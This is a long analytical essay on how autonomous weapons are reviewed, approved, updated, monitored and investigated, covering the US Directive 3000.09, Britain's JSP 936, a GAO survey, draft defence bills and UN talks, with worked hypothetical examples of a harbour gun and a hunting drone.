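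Suppose that, in the earlier example with 500 targets a day, a program compares every target with a new satellite image, flags 80 percent of the outdated records and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would send the analysts about 33 records a day, well within their limit of 50. If they catch 90 percent of the real errors among these, the number of wrong sites hit falls from about nine a day to about three. The program would prevent most of the errors, but the force would still hit nearly 30 times as many wrong sites as it did when it attacked 50 targets a day.

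A direct comparison would need records of which strikes used which software, along with independent investigations of who died. If 2 percent of ordinary strikes hit the wrong people and software halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 strikes with the software and 2,300 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to make sure that commanders had not kept the software for the easier targets. The United States carries out enough strikes in a large air campaign to make such a study possible, but outsiders cannot do it while the military keeps secret which strikes used AI.

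## Who reviews and approves such systems

The officials who see a weapon's hazard log, test results and legal advice before anyone uses it are best placed to stop it if it is dangerous. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but many autonomous weapons never undergo this review.

### Weapons that skip the senior review

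The US Department of Defense exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people. For example, a gun on the breakwater of a US Navy harbour would not need the review if it picked its own targets under an operator's supervision, fired at empty drone boats and protected warships with sailors aboard.

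The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode, operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against materiel targets, and weapons, such as jammers, that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. It does not cover mines at all, even one like CAPTOR that picked its own targets.

An exempt weapon still needs testing, a legal review and approval through ordinary procurement. Its program should also record why the weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding.

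The exemption depends on what a weapon is for, which is a poor guide to how often it will hit the wrong target. There is a reasonable case for exempting defensive guns, since navies have used them for decades and sailors may die while a review is under way. But Patriot's automatic mode, which defended bases under an operator's supervision, would apparently have qualified too. Equipment targets can have people inside, as did the two friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries destroyed in 2003.

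### Taking a hunting drone through both reviews

The navy now wants to catch the drone boats before they get near the harbour. It proposes a drone that patrols 200 square kilometres of coastal water for up to a day, uses the gun's classifier to find drone boats and attacks them with small missiles. If traffic there were as dense as in the harbour, the drone would meet about 48 harmless boats a day that fit the target profile.

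The drone probably needs the senior review, because the exemption for bases and crewed ships covers only "local defense". The directive doesn't define "local", so the program's managers could argue that 200 square kilometres qualifies. They might have a stronger case if they said that the drone escorts an uncrewed patrol boat, because the exemption for defending uncrewed vessels doesn't mention local defence or sudden attacks and, read literally, could cover a long search over open water. If the managers are unsure whether the drone needs approval, the service can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which advises the senior officials.

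Assume that the program goes ahead with the review. All three officials have to approve the drone at each stage, so any one of them can stop it:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
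| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over force | Demonstrations of the drone, its displays and its training confirm this |
| Time and area | The drone will finish attacks within the intended limits, or else stop or ask | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Protections are in place, as is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
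| Testing | Plans are strict enough for the harm a wrongful attack could do | Tests have assessed the drone in realistic conditions, and its makers can reprogram it quickly |
| Crew | No separate item | Operators have adequate training and controls they can understand |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's principles | Use of the drone will be consistent with them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

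At the first review, the officials might ask what the drone does when a ferry is 80 metres from its target. If it fires, they can have the designers add a safety margin while the design is still easy to change. At the second review, they should see test results, including how crews behaved when the drone prompted them for help.

In the first review, officials verify that the design accounts for risk to non-targets. The list for the second review, years later, has no separate item on that risk; officials verify that tests have assessed performance in general. The directive's overall policy still applies to the finished weapon, and a careful official would ask again about non-targets such as ferries, but the list can be completed without asking.

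Formal development usually begins once the preliminary design is finished. "Fielding" means any operational use, regardless of how the Pentagon bought the weapon, but does not include tests, exercises or experiments. The navy could therefore fly prototypes in an exercise for months before the second review. This helps to find faults, but it also builds pressure to approve a drone that sailors already know and want.

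The navy needs a new approval if the drone's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the officials approved. Moving the drone from a quiet coast to a busy strait would probably require a new approval, even if its software stayed the same.

### Waivers, and what Congress learns

Any of the officials who sign the two reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or put a time limit on a waiver. If drone boats sank a warship, for example, the deputy secretary could let the navy field the hunting drone without the second review. The waiver would lift only the senior review. The directive's testing rules and the separate duty to carry out a legal review would still apply, although the navy might do both badly if it were rushed.

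The Congressional Research Service summarises three laws that require the Pentagon to keep Congress informed. The defence secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The Pentagon must report each year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence act for 2026 added a requirement to notify Congress of any waiver. The committees cannot use these laws to block a decision by objecting to it, but they can ask questions, hold hearings and withhold money later.

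The public cannot tell how many systems the reviewers have approved or turned down, because senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons at all. If the reviewers reject nothing, it may be because programs prepare well or because the reviewers are lenient.

The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. A presidential memorandum in June allowed 90 days for a revision, and in late July Tan was still arguing over how to update the directive's definitions. The deadline passed in September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

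Part of the review can change without an edit to the directive. Officials must verify that a weapon using AI is consistent with the Pentagon's 2022 responsible-AI strategy. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy, which according to GAO clarified that responsible AI means using models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. The new strategy made a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that Hegseth also told the Pentagon's AI office to align existing guidance with the strategy. If that guidance becomes looser, weapons will have to meet a lower standard in this part of the review, and the law on notifying Congress covers only changes to the directive.

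### The legal review

Military lawyers review new weapons separately. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only a minority are known to have a standing procedure for these reviews, and none has to publish the results. The United States has not joined, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, including those exempt from the senior review.

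For the hunting drone, the lawyers would first check whether any treaty bans the drone or its missiles. They would then ask whether the missiles cause needless suffering, and whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. They judge the weapon in its normal and expected use. The commander still has to judge, at the time, whether a particular attack is lawful.

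With an ordinary missile, the lawyers can answer the question about discrimination largely from data on how close it lands to its aim point. The hunting drone also chooses the aim point, so they need to know how often it mistakes a fishing boat for a drone boat, in which weather and among what traffic. They have to read test reports critically, or work with someone who can, and decide how many mistakes are too many, because the law sets no acceptable error rate. They can also attach conditions to an approval. Allowing the navy to use the drone only at night in waters it has closed to civilians, for example, could matter more to fishermen than the verdict itself.

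### Approving a weapon that keeps changing

A legal or senior review examines a weapon as it is at one moment. Developers may later retrain its classifier every few weeks and send out the new version, though few people propose letting a weapon learn freely during a battle. The directive requires that developers be able to make such updates quickly, but it also requires a fresh approval when the algorithms change substantially, so the two requirements can conflict.

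Suppose the enemy starts towing a decoy that the hunting drone attacks every time. The developers retrain the classifier in two days, but a full review takes 60. The navy can wait while the drone wastes missiles on decoys for two months, or let an unreviewed model choose what to attack. If the developers produce a new version every two weeks, four more will be ready before the first review is finished.

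The reviewers could instead approve a range of changes in advance. The American regulator of medical devices already does this for some software that uses machine learning. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each new version must pass, and can then release versions within that plan without applying again. For the drone, the plan might allow retraining on new pictures of drone boats but not adding a new kind of target.

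Small changes can still add up. If every monthly update raises the share of harmless boats that the drone wrongly flags by a tenth, no single update looks alarming, but after a year the share has grown by a factor of

$$1.1^{12} \approx 3.1.$$

The plan should compare each new version of the system with the one officials approved, rather than with the version before it. This fits the directive, under which the test for a modified weapon is whether it falls outside the previous approval. The plan should also require fresh test data each time, so that developers cannot tune the system to a known test.

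Most of the changes the US government pursued in 2026 concerned the speed of approval more than its method. Hegseth's January strategy set new timelines for AI development and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It is unclear whether the board can waive the senior review, because the directive requiring that review is policy rather than law but reserves waivers to the deputy secretary. In June President Trump told the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Pentagon's AI office is also using what it calls policy sandboxes, in which several agencies compare AI projects with existing rules to find gaps and safety problems. This seems a sensible way to find rules that cause delay without protecting anyone.

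Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth issued a memo in November to speed up the historically lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. The harbour gun is such a weapon, but it already does not need the senior review, so any time saved would have to come from procurement, testing or safety boards.

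### Britain's rules for dependable AI

The British Ministry of Defence has no exact counterpart to the American senior review. Its main rules are in JSP 936, a November 2024 directive on "dependable" AI that covers office software as well as weapons. Teams must assess a project's ethical risks and manage them from planning to disposal. Each major part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to see that this happens, and more senior people decide on the riskiest projects.

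Five principles guide the assessment: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, the reduction of bias and harm, and reliability. British policy also rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Neither this phrase nor the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" specifies how much involvement is required, so that has to be argued case by case. For example, a British drone that hunts for targets might pass if it has a good radio link but fail if it spends a day out of contact.

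Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, which requires it to conduct legal reviews. Lawyers at a military research centre in Shrivenham carry them out.

The senior officers issued a progress report in 2025, when JSP 936 was about a year old. It mainly describes the work of setting up the system, such as appointing and training people and writing procedures. The officials who run the system wrote the report, so it is weak evidence of whether the rules would stop a bad weapon. One advantage of the British approach over the American one is that it does not exempt a defensive gun from ethical assessment because of what the gun defends. The same breadth has a drawback, because officers who must also consider payroll software have less time for weapons.

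### GAO's survey of ten projects

In October 2026 GAO, the congressional auditor, published evidence on how American programs apply such principles. It asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition, surveillance processing and tools for tactical decisions, so some were much closer to a weapon than others. Officials answered between June and August 2025, and GAO updated its descriptions of the projects to March 2026.

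Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Hazard teams are supposed to find risks, so the four who had identified none are more worrying, unless their projects were at a very early stage. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) instead presents the six teams' findings as a warning sign.

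Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, six broad aims from a 2021 memo. If a drone's requirements omit monitoring, for example, its contractor may leave out the equipment that records the classifier's inputs, and adding it later is expensive.

Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the project's output after deployment, and the other three did not know. An autonomous weapon cannot properly pass the second senior review without a monitoring regime, so not knowing would be serious for a program close to fielding, but less so for one that has just begun. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were in early stages. She also stressed that the tenets come from a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction.

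All ten parts of the Pentagon surveyed had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet, and nine had set up oversight bodies or started to, according to EconoTimes. But the council where they are supposed to discuss responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials in four of the ten said working together could have helped with problems they ran into during that gap. The division that supports them had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill more. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

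The auditors say their ten projects cannot represent the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February. Even if they had drawn the ten at random and got three uncertain answers, the true share of uncertain answers could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The staffing figures cover the whole division, so they do not have this problem.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the missing staff. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

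### Is delay the larger danger?

Hegseth thinks reviews like these can do more harm than good. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, he complained of staffing and committee cycles "measured in months and years". He described military AI as a race in which the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system's behaviour matches what its users intend.

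He has a point that safety engineers sometimes neglect. While officials study the hunting drone, the enemy's boats keep coming, and nobody holds an inquiry into a committee meeting after a ship sinks. Suppose that the drone would save $L$ lives a month and that a review delays it by $D$ months. Suppose also that the review has a probability $q$ of finding and fixing a fault that would otherwise kill $H$ people. Counting every life equally, the review saves more lives than it costs if

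$$q\,H > L\,D.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone would save two sailors a month, and that reviewing it first has a one-in-five chance of preventing the deaths of 40 ferry passengers. The review would save eight lives on average. If it takes six months, 12 sailors die whom the drone would have saved, so the navy should skip the review. If it takes two months, only four die, and the review is worth doing. In peacetime the drone saves nobody for the moment, so even a slow review causes no deaths directly.

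The sum is too simple, because the law does not let a commander trade passengers' lives for sailors' lives one for one. It still suggests that Hegseth's argument is strongest for weapons that troops need today, for which the directive already has a waiver. The argument is much weaker as a reason to hurry every program in peacetime, unless a few months' delay now would leave the country behind when a war starts. That could happen, but it is hard to show for any particular weapon.

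Critics also argue that caution can help the military adopt AI faster. GAO argues that the Pentagon has to develop AI responsibly so that troops can adopt it "quickly and confidently", and the department made the same case in its 2022 strategy. The Patriot missile system's experience supports this argument, because the restrictions that followed its friendly-fire accidents largely ended its role in the 2003 war.

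How officials save time also matters, because adding reviewers could shorten $D$ without changing $q$, whereas dropping tests shortens $D$ but lowers $q$. A department that wants faster reviews but leaves seven of ten posts empty in its responsible-AI division does not seem to be making much effort to add reviewers. Outside the Pentagon, AI researchers and international organisations object more broadly that unpredictable weapons could endanger soldiers and civilians and make wars escalate faster. The inequality leaves out escalation, which could be the largest harm.

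### Reviewers who work for the buyer

Everyone who signs the reviews in the United States works for the department that wants the weapon. The working group that advises them includes the Pentagon's lawyers, AI office and test office, and several parts of the Joint Staff. All its members must be federal employees or serving military personnel, so no outside engineer or representative of civilians can sit on it.

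There are good reasons to keep reviewers inside the Pentagon. They can read secret test results and enemy threat data, and they understand what happens to a ship without defences. Their interests also differ. The under secretary for policy does not run weapons programs and may care more about how allies would react to an accident. A lawyer who approves an unlawful weapon risks their career.

The officials who review these weapons all answer to the defense secretary, and a secretary who wants speed can make that known. The Pentagon's AI office reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it moved to the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the officials who sign the first review. The test office, which also reports to Congress, has lost most of its staff. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force,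 whose branches help review weapons. These changes don't show that any official has approved a weapon improperly, but they do mean that several checks that look separate on the organization chart could weaken together.

After the Nimrod inquiry, Britain's Ministry of Defence set up an aviation regulator within the ministry but separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft. The ministry's AI ethics panel includes outside experts, but it only advises and cannot stop a project. An American version of the regulator could give outsiders with security clearances access to the test data and let them send a dissent directly to Congress. That would cost little and leave the decision with the Defense Department.

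### What Congress and the United Nations might add

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would write the directive's senior review process into law. Only Congress could then change the process, which the Pentagon can now rewrite as its own policy, and a board with the power to waive internal policy could not waive it.

The draft also gives more detail on what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to allow human supervision, offer a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets. An assessor can test for these features. The hunting drone might have difficulty meeting the supervision requirement, because an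 operator cannot supervise it while the enemy is jamming its radio. Much would depend on whether the drone must only *allow* supervision or must have it during every attack.

The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI. The one flat prohibition is on letting AI or autonomy decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Republican majority accepted text that largely follows a Democratic bill, which suggests broader support than most AI rules attract. Committee approval is an early step, and the text won't bind the Pentagon unless both chambers pass the same version and the president signs it.

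International rules are further off. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Powers including the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty at a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

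The parties gave their expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support one or are open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the agreement watered down.

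Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus forum and write one among themselves, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties, and both would probably stay out of this one. Even a treaty that every state joined might leave each state to review its own weapons, as Article 36 does. Three Pentagon officials would then still decide whether to approve the hunting drone, but they would also have to check that it complied with the treaty.

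## Keeping a fielded system safe

Officials approve a weapon based on tests of particular software, in a particular setting, against the enemy as it was at the time. Any of the three can change within weeks of fielding.

In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The Army had expected Patriot to move often and run for a few hours at a time, but this battery had been running for about 100 hours. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each one. The error had grown to

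$$100 \times 3{,}600 \times 10 \times 0.000000095 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}.$$

In February 1991, the clock in a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran had drifted by about a third of a second after 100 hours of continuous running. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for the incoming missile in the wrong place. Israel had reported the drift two weeks earlier. The Army had warned users about "very long" running times without saying how long that was, and its corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

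The way the unit used the battery had made old software dangerous. The harbour gun could become dangerous in the same way if a unit moved it to a river mouth full of canoes. The Department of Defense requires commanders to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval, so a unit should not move the gun there on its own initiative. Approval can also go out of date when developers update the software or retrain the classifier, or when the enemy changes its boats.

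### Controlling a change

Suppose the enemy starts draping its drone boats with nets and floats so that they look like fishing boats. The developers retrain the harbour gun's classifier on pictures of the disguised boats. They first record the change in the configuration baseline, including the reason for it, the new training pictures and a digital fingerprint of the new model. The safety team then works out which claims in the safety case depend on the classifier:

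| Safety claim | Could the new classifier affect it? | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| The gun rarely mistakes a harmless boat for a drone | Yes, especially fishing boats with nets on deck | Recorded traffic and new pictures of fishing boats |
| The gun holds fire if the camera cannot see the deck | Yes, because it may have learned to treat a covered deck as empty | Trials with nets, spray and smoke |
| The operator has time to answer the gun's questions | Yes, if the gun now asks more often | A drill with an ordinary crew |
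| The gun never fires outside the closed zone | Not directly, because a separate controller checks the zone | A fingerprint check and a short firing test |

For the first claim, the team can run both versions of the classifier on last year's recordings. Suppose the old version wrongly flagged 100 boats and the new one wrongly flags 80. Of those 80, 30 are boats that the old version had cleared, and 25 of those 30 are pilot launches. The new version would create a danger to people on pilot launches that the total number of errors would not show.

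The team can also run the new version on the gun in "shadow mode", where it classifies passing boats but cannot affect firing. This provides realistic evidence at no risk to the boats, but two weeks of harbour traffic includes fewer than 400 boats.

Someone outside the development team then approves or rejects the change. The crew should keep the old version ready in case the new one causes problems, but the old version may not recognise the disguised drones. The team should therefore decide beforehand what the gun may do after a rollback. For example, it could be allowed to fire only when an operator approves each burst.

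### Operating states and the state transition matrix

The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A state transition matrix describes which states the system can move between. A simplified harbour gun has four states. In Safe it is disarmed, in Watch it searches for targets, in Ready it aims at a boat that meets all its conditions, and in Fire it shoots:

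| From | To Safe | To Watch | To Ready | To Fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | – | Yes | No | No |
| Watch | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Ready | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Fire | Yes | Yes | No | – |

One of the gun's rules requires an operator to renew its permission after it has attacked four boats. Suppose the software adds one to its count whenever the gun goes from Fire back to Watch. To deal with swarms, the developers now let the gun go straight from Fire to Ready, which changes the "No" in the bottom row to "Yes". The count no longer rises during a swarm, so the gun can attack more than four boats without an operator renewing its permission.

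Each state still works as before, so testers who examined the states one at a time would find nothing wrong. They would have to run the whole gun through several attacks in a row to find the problem.

Writing the table as a matrix $A$, with 1 for "Yes" and 0 for everything else, shows why one new transition can matter so much. Each entry of $A^n$ is the number of $n$-step routes between two states. The change raises the Fire-to-Fire entry of $A^2$ from 0 to 1, because the gun can now shoot twice without passing through Watch. The number of possible ten-step sequences that start in Safe rises from 274 to 512.

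The Department of Defense requires testers to look for new operating states after a software change. Its test office (DOT&E) can then order tailored tests of each new or revised state, and a change to the matrix "may require" an operational test of the whole system. That leaves a lot to the judgement of an office that has lost most of its staff. Real weapons also have far more states. If the gun's status included ten yes-or-no readings, such as whether the radio link works, it would have 4,096 states and nearly 17 million possible transitions, so testers would have to rely heavily on automated tools.

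The rule also fits learned software poorly. Retraining the classifier changes how readily the gun moves from Watch to Ready but leaves the matrix the same. A retrained version that mistakes pilot launches for drones could be more dangerous than the new transition, yet it would not count as a change to the matrix. The directive requires appropriate testing of any change, but a program that reserved its thorough tests for changes to the matrix would not run them on the retrained classifier.

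### Fast updates in Ukraine

In Ukraine, drone makers often change radios, frequencies and software within weeks, because Russian forces adapt their jamming about as quickly. The defence analyst Daniel Patt told Congress in 2024 that the hit rate of American Excalibur guided shells in Ukraine had fallen from 70 percent to 6 percent in six weeks.

The directive requires rapid reprogramming, as well as tests after each change to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Both requirements are reasonable, and Dhahran showed that a slow correction can kill people. But if developers release a new version every two weeks and testers run ten live trials a night, each version gets 140 trials. Even if the system makes no mistakes in those trials, they support only the claim that its error rate is below about one in 47.

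The conflict between updating quickly and testing thoroughly is less severe if the amount of testing depends on what changed. If a person still picks each target, a new radio frequency mostly affects whether the drone gets there, and a day of tests may be enough. A retrained classifier on a drone that picks its own targets can change who is killed, so it needs much more testing. Many of the fastest changes in Ukraine are of the first kind, so the war is weaker evidence for rushing updates to target selection than it first appears. But even a radio change can have side effects if it makes the drone lose contact more often and fall back on its preset behaviour.

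If ten brigades each fit their own parts to the same model of drone, nobody may know which drones contain a faulty component.

AI is likely to increase the pressure on testers. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the new procedures took effect on 8 September 2026. If developers can write an update in hours, most of the remaining delay will be testing, and managers in a hurry will want to cut it.

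The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would make each verification expire after three years. A Senate committee based much of its text on autonomous weapons on this bill. The time limit would catch weapons that nobody has updated while the world around them changed, but a weapon with fortnightly updates would go through 78 versions in that time. The bill also appears to leave a gap, because its testing rules, including those on retesting, apply only to weapons covered by its general policy, and it exempts operator-supervised defensive guns from that policy. The directive's retesting rules have no such exemption, so the harbour gun's retesting would still depend on a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

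### What to record and when to stop

The harbour gun should record the sensor data, the software version, the classifier's score, and whether each firing condition was true, false or unknown for every boat it tracks. It should also record each change of state and each order from the operator, with the time. It should keep these records even when it does not fire. If an interlock stops the gun from firing at a helicopter, the crew may never notice, but the engineers need to know that it nearly fired.

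Someone also has to read the system's logs. The crew could check the alarms after each watch, while analysts who do not work for the developer compare the boats flagged over a week with the camera images. DOT&E sets the standards for collecting data after fielding. The service that owns the weapon must provide for monitoring, but officials on three of the ten projects in GAO's survey could not confirm that it had. A House subcommittee's draft for the 2027 defence bill would expand a demonstration of near-real-time monitoring on weapon platforms, according to the House Armed Services Committee.

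The navy should agree in advance on what will make it suspend the gun's automatic mode. It should do so after a single burst at a harmless boat, or if the software does not match the baseline. A less obvious decline needs a numerical limit. If about 200 harmless boats pass each week and the approved classifier wrongly flags 1 percent, analysts should expect two mistakes a week. They might suspend automatic fire if there are seven or more in a week, which would happen by chance about once every four years. If the error rate tripled, each week would have roughly a 39 percent chance of reaching the limit, so the analysts would probably notice within a month.

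A lower limit would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms, each of which weakens the harbour's defences. The directive requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate AI that shows unintended behaviour, but it does not specify when they should do so. A local commander can stop one gun, but if forty guns run the same version, someone needs the authority to suspend it on all of them.

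### Investigating accidents and near misses

Near misses are valuable because they are much more common than accidents. In the earlier example of the warship's gun, the interlock cut the expected number of helicopter shootings from 1 to 0.02 per ship. Over 25 years, a fleet of 60 ships would have about 59 blocked shots, or more than two a year, and only about one shooting despite the interlock. A navy that investigated only shootings might wait decades for lessons it could have learned much sooner from the blocked shots.

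In US civil aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes independently of the airlines and their regulator. It looks for causes rather than someone to punish, and publishes its recommendations. NASA runs a separate confidential system for reporting near misses, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

The American armed services also separate learning from blame. After a serious aircraft accident, they typically hold a confidential safety investigation and a separate one that can support discipline or legal claims. But the services run both themselves, so an investigator may have to conclude that a senior officer in their own service accepted a bad risk, or that the service bought a bad weapon.

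Civilian investigators have examined an accident involving a military aircraft before. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The safety board found that helicopters and airliners near that airport had passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times in just over three years. The government already had the data but had not acted on the pattern. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate's draft of the 2027 defence act, includes a section on implementing the board's recommendations to the Pentagon.

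Investigators on a similar board for weapons would need security clearances and a right to see the raw logs. The board could publish its safety recommendations while keeping details of the sensors secret. It would be slower than an internal inquiry, so commanders would still need the power to suspend a weapon at once.

### The proposed incident repository

The Senate committee's text would create a repository of data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. Units could then learn of faults that others had already seen. Public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute because they mostly collect press reports, which the Federation of American Scientists says probably cover a small fraction of incidents.

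Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the House and Senate drafts both included some form of AI incident reporting. According to a law firm's summary, *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, the House subcommittee's draft would let military and contractor personnel report any event in which an AI system causes unintended harm or could foreseeably do so, leaves its approved limits, or performs materially worse. This definition has an advantage over the Senate's categories. The harbour gun did not fail when it killed the ferry passengers, and it behaved as its officers had specified, so someone could argue that the case did not belong in the Senate's repository. It would qualify under the House wording because the deaths were unintended.

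Neither proposal was law as of 8 December 2026, the date of the House bill's text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) provides for a "test and evaluation repository". Despite the similar name, this is a catalogue of places to test weapons, according to the House committee's explanation of its earlier draft.

A repository would also depend on people being willing to report. A sailor who admits almost shooting down a helicopter may fear for their career. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill from Senator Mark Kelly, would let operators report concerns about reliability without fear of reprisal. Automatic logs would help because they record blocked shots even if nobody reports them.

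### When combat destroys the evidence

An airliner's recorders are built to survive a crash, but an attack drone blows itself up. The wreckage may lie behind enemy lines, the witnesses may be dead, and jamming may have cut off the video. These difficulties limit the evidence and distort what survives.

Suppose a force launches 1,000 drones, of which 200 meet jamming. Ten percent of the jammed drones and 1 percent of the others attack the wrong target, which makes 28 wrongful attacks, or 2.8 percent. If records survive from only 20 percent of the jammed drones but 90 percent of the others, investigators will have 760 records showing about 11 wrongful attacks. They will calculate an error rate of 1.5 percent, about half the true rate.

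Designers can lose fewer records by having the drone send its state changes and target scores back before impact, which use far less data than video, and by keeping a copy of the software and orders at the launcher. Investigators should count missing records and estimate error rates separately for jammed and unjammed drones. None of this works if jamming blocks every message from launch to impact, which is a reason to limit how far such a drone may search.

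Secrecy is a weaker excuse because the hidden evidence still exists. For example, the Pentagon did not need to visit the school in Minab to check when its own database had last been updated.
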